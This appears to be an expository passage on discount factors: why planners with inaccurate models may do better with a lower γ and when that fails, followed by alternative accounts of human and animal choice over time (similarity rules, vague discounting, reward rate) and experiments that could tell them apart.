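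Suppose option A gives a reward of 1 now and 0.5 at every later step. Option B gives nothing now and 0.48 at every later step, but after a few lucky trials the planner estimates 0.52. If we judge the options with γ = 0.99, A is worth 50.5 and B is worth 47.5. A planner that also uses 0.99 values B at 51.5 and chooses it, which loses 3 in value. A planner that uses 0.9 values A at 5.5 and B at 4.7, and correctly chooses A. The error of 0.04 is multiplied by 99 at the higher factor and by only 9 at the lower one. But if B really did give 0.52, the less patient planner would still choose A and lose about 1.

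Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit as protection against overfitting, or mistaking accidents in the data for real patterns. A planner with more candidate policies has more chances to pick one that only looks good by luck. They therefore count the policies that could be best under some possible model, given known rewards. With γ = 0 and no ties between immediate rewards, there is only one, because the planner takes the largest immediate reward. The number never falls as γ rises, and with ten states and two actions it eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

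They also prove a limit on the planner's loss. With rewards between 0 and 1, an evaluation factor of g and n observations of each action in each state, it is

(g − γ)/((1 − g)(1 − γ)) + 2/(1 − γ)² × √(log(2SAP/δ)/(2n)).

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, P is the number of candidate policies, and the limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The first term is the loss from looking less far ahead, which shrinks as γ rises. The second is the loss from the inaccurate model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. The formula correctly shows the direction of these effects but gives little idea of their size. With ten states, two actions, 1,000 observations of each action in each state, g = 0.99 and δ = 5%, the limit at γ = 0.7 is about 98.5, only slightly below 100, the most any policy can lose.

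In experiments, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments, each with ten states and two actions, and built models of them from 5 to 50 short runs of random behaviour. The best discount factor for planning could be well below the 0.99 used for evaluation, and it tended to rise with the amount of data. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found the same pattern, and *POMRL* (2022) reports that prior knowledge of the true model also favours a higher factor.

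Later research supports this result but recommends it less generally. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) finds that the benefit of a low discount factor depends on how evenly the data cover the environment and how quickly the effect of the starting state fades, and that a low factor does harm in some settings.

Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization*, identify a weakness in planning with a lower discount factor. Planning with 0.9 instead of 0.99 gives the same policy as keeping 0.99 and changing the model so that each step has a 1 in 11 chance of jumping to a random state, whatever the agent does. The jump has the same distribution everywhere, so it adds the same amount to every action's value. Future rewards can therefore affect the choice only through the 10 in 11 chance that no jump happens.

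That share of 1/11 is the same for every action, however much data the planner has on it. It amounts to adding one imaginary observation for an action with 10 real ones, and 100 for an action with 1,000. A sensible correction would instead rely more on the model where there is more data. Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, use this view to develop other ways of preventing overfitting.

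Looking less far ahead can also make a planner miss its goal. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives the example of a line of six positions with the goal at one end. The agent starts at the other end, where staying costs 1 per step for ever, while walking to the goal costs 3 per step for five steps and nothing afterwards. With γ = 0.9, the total discounted cost is 10 for staying and 12.3 for walking, so the agent never leaves. It walks only if γ is above about 0.92. The paper notes that a careful choice of γ could prevent this, and calls discounting a heuristic because it depends on that choice.

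Two other papers show that a lower discount factor γ can hurt performance in larger tasks. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an ordinary planner with one that also values information. At γ = 0.99, the second planner's success rate was 22 percentage points higher in a bandit task and 7 points higher in a diagnosis task. At γ = 0.9, the two behaved identically because neither looked far enough ahead to account for the combined value of several observations. In *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026), raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 helped every agent on a long task with rare rewards, even though all of them learned from a fixed set of data. So limited data alone is not a reason to lower the discount factor. The designer has to weigh errors in the model against how late the important rewards come.

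### Comparing sums and dates separately

A person choosing between two payments may not work out a value for either. In *"Economics and Psychology"?* (2003), Rubinstein suggests that many people use a procedure like this:

1. If one payment is both larger and earlier, take it.
2. Otherwise, check whether the two sums look similar and whether the two dates do. If only one pair looks similar, ignore it and decide by the other.
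3. If that doesn't settle the matter, use some other criterion.

This can explain the choice between 100 and 110 dollars. Days 30 and 31 seem similar, so a person who sees a real difference between the sums takes the 110. Today and tomorrow seem different, so the same person goes on to the third step, which may favour the 100.

Rubinstein designed questions on which this procedure and discounting disagree. He asked one group of students to choose between $467.00 in June 2004 and $607.07 a year later, and 55% chose to wait. He asked another group to choose between $467.00 on 16 June 2005 and $467.39 the next day, and 54% took the earlier payment. If a discounter's discount rate is constant or falls with delay, and it won't wait a day for 39 cents in June 2005, it shouldn't wait a day for 39 cents at any earlier date either. It should therefore refuse to wait a year from June 2004 for less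 than 365 × $0.39 = $142.35, and the first question offered only $140.07. Rubinstein's explanation is that 39 cents seems negligible, so people decide by date.

Both majorities were small, and they came from different people. In a stronger test, 81 students answered both questions. Of these, 42 preferred $997 on 1 November to $1,000 on 1 December, but 19 of those 42 had turned down the same trade when it applied to four payments at once.

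The rule's first step implies that people should put off a payment if the sum stays the same. Stevens (2016), in *Intertemporal similarity*, asked 68 students when they would rather pay 10 dollars, and 35 mostly chose the earlier date while 31 mostly chose the later one. Neither the rule nor ordinary discounting explains the preference for paying early.

Rubinstein also doesn't say in advance which dates look similar. Days 30 and 31 have to look alike to explain the reversal, but 16 and 17 June have to look different to explain the choice about 39 cents, even though they are years away.

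Stevens dealt with this by giving 64 participants in Germany choices between delayed payments, then asking them which sums and which delays they considered similar. The similarity rule settled 62% of the questions on average, and it predicted 85.7% of those choices correctly, compared with 64.9% for hyperbolic discounting. Using similarity first and discounting only for the remaining questions was more accurate than discounting alone by 7 percentage points in this experiment, 23 in a second and 3 in a third. However, participants rated similarity after making their choices, so some may have fitted their ratings to those choices.

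### When discounted values are too close to call

Manzini and Mariotti (2004), in *A Vague Theory of Choice over Time*, keep discounting but limit its role. Their agent compares payments in three steps:

1. Discount both payments exponentially. If one is worth more by a margin greater than σ, take it.
2. Otherwise, take the larger sum.
3. If the sums are equal, take the earlier one.

Let the daily discount factor be 0.8 and σ be 5. The agent values 100 dollars today at 100 and 110 dollars tomorrow at 88, so it takes the 100. If both payments are moved four days later, the values are 41.0 and 36.0. The gap is just under σ, so the agent chooses the 110. Delaying both payments further narrows the gap.

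The rule fails badly when payments are far apart in time. An agent with these settings values $100 in two weeks at 4.4, which is less than σ, so it would rather have $101 in a thousand years. The rule also conflicts with Rubinstein's result. An agent that couldn't distinguish $467.00 from $467.39 a day later would take the larger sum, but most of his students didn't.

This agent can also have cyclic preferences. Suppose it can have 10 now, 16 after one step or 22 after two, with a discount factor of 0.5 and a σ of 3. The discounted values are 10, 8 and 5.5. The agent prefers 10 to 22 because their discounted values differ by more than σ. In the other two comparisons the difference is less than σ, so the agent chooses the larger undiscounted amount, preferring 22 to 16 and 16 to 10.

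A naive agent expects that if it waits one step, it will then keep waiting for the 22. It prefers 10 now to 22 later, so it takes the 10. But after one step it would have taken the 16, which it prefers to the 10. Manzini and Mariotti call this the "now or never fallacy", in which the agent acts too early because it wrongly expects to keep putting things off.

### Reward per unit of time

An animal that feeds all day has a reason to care about delay that has nothing to do with preferring the present. Each minute spent waiting for one meal is a minute lost to finding the next. A simple rule for such an animal has three steps:

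1. For each option, add the delay to the pause that follows before the next choice.
2. Divide the reward by this total time.
3. Take the option with the highest result.

For a reward A at delay t and a pause of T, the result is

A/(T + t) = (A/T) × 1/(1 + t/T),

which is the hyperbolic formula with k = 1/T. Stevens notes that researchers first developed the standard hyperbolic model to describe pigeons making the same choice again and again, which is where a rule like this works best.

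With a four-day pause after each reward, k is 0.25. Taking 100 dollars at once brings in 25 dollars a day, while waiting a day for 110 brings in 22. If the choice keeps coming back, the agent is right to take the 100, because in 20 days it collects 500 dollars instead of 440. If the choice comes only once and nothing follows, the same rule costs it 10 dollars.

The rule can also fail when choices repeat. Suppose each round consists of a 30-day wait, the choice and then the four-day pause. Always waiting for the 110 earns 110/35 = 3.14 dollars a day, while always taking the 100 earns 100/34 = 2.94. But on day 30 an agent following the rule ignores the time already spent, compares 100/4 = 25 with 110/5 = 22, and takes the 100. An agent that maximised its long-run rate would wait, because the extra day brings in 10 dollars and costs it 3.14 in later rounds. The reversal comes from applying the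 rule afresh on day 30, not from seeking the highest long-run rate.

### Telling a rule from a preference

All these agents can choose 100 dollars today and 110 dollars in the more distant future, so more questions of that kind won't tell them apart. An experimenter has to change something that matters to one agent and not to another. The table assumes that utility is proportional to the size of the reward.

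| Change | Hyperbolic discounter | Agent with noisy foresight | Similarity rule | Reward-rate rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make future rewards easier to imagine | No effect | More patient | No clear prediction | No effect |
| Multiply both rewards by ten | No effect | More patient if it thinks harder about large stakes | Can change the choice | No effect |
| Lengthen the pause after each reward | No effect | No effect | No effect | More patient |

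If the pause is 20 days instead of four, an agent earns 5 dollars a day by taking 100 dollars at once and 5.24 dollars a day by waiting for 110, so an agent following the reward-rate rule now waits.

Several experiments have tried the first change. Gabaix and Laibson cite one by Imas, Kuhn and Mironova in which people divided a task between now and later, and those who had to spend an hour deciding chose more patiently. Familiar tasks can have a similar effect. In work by Blanchard and Hayden, monkeys seemed to discount by 10% a second in an abstract computer task but very little in a foraging task with the same timing. A fixed taste for early rewards would have shown up in both tasks. The experiment with people is less decisive, because an hour's delay might also weaken a temptation.

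Offering an agent a way to bind its future choices helps distinguish a discounter from a patient planner with poor foresight only if the agent gives something up for it, since noisy foresight alone would not explain that choice. An agent that refuses could have poor foresight, or it could be a naive discounter, which does not expect its preferences to change.

People may have both poor foresight and a true time preference. Gabaix and Laibson expect discounting caused by poor foresight to disappear once a person knows exactly what each reward will be like. If an experimenter could give people that knowledge, guarantee the rewards and keep the choice from affecting later choices, any remaining discounting would be much better evidence of a true time preference.
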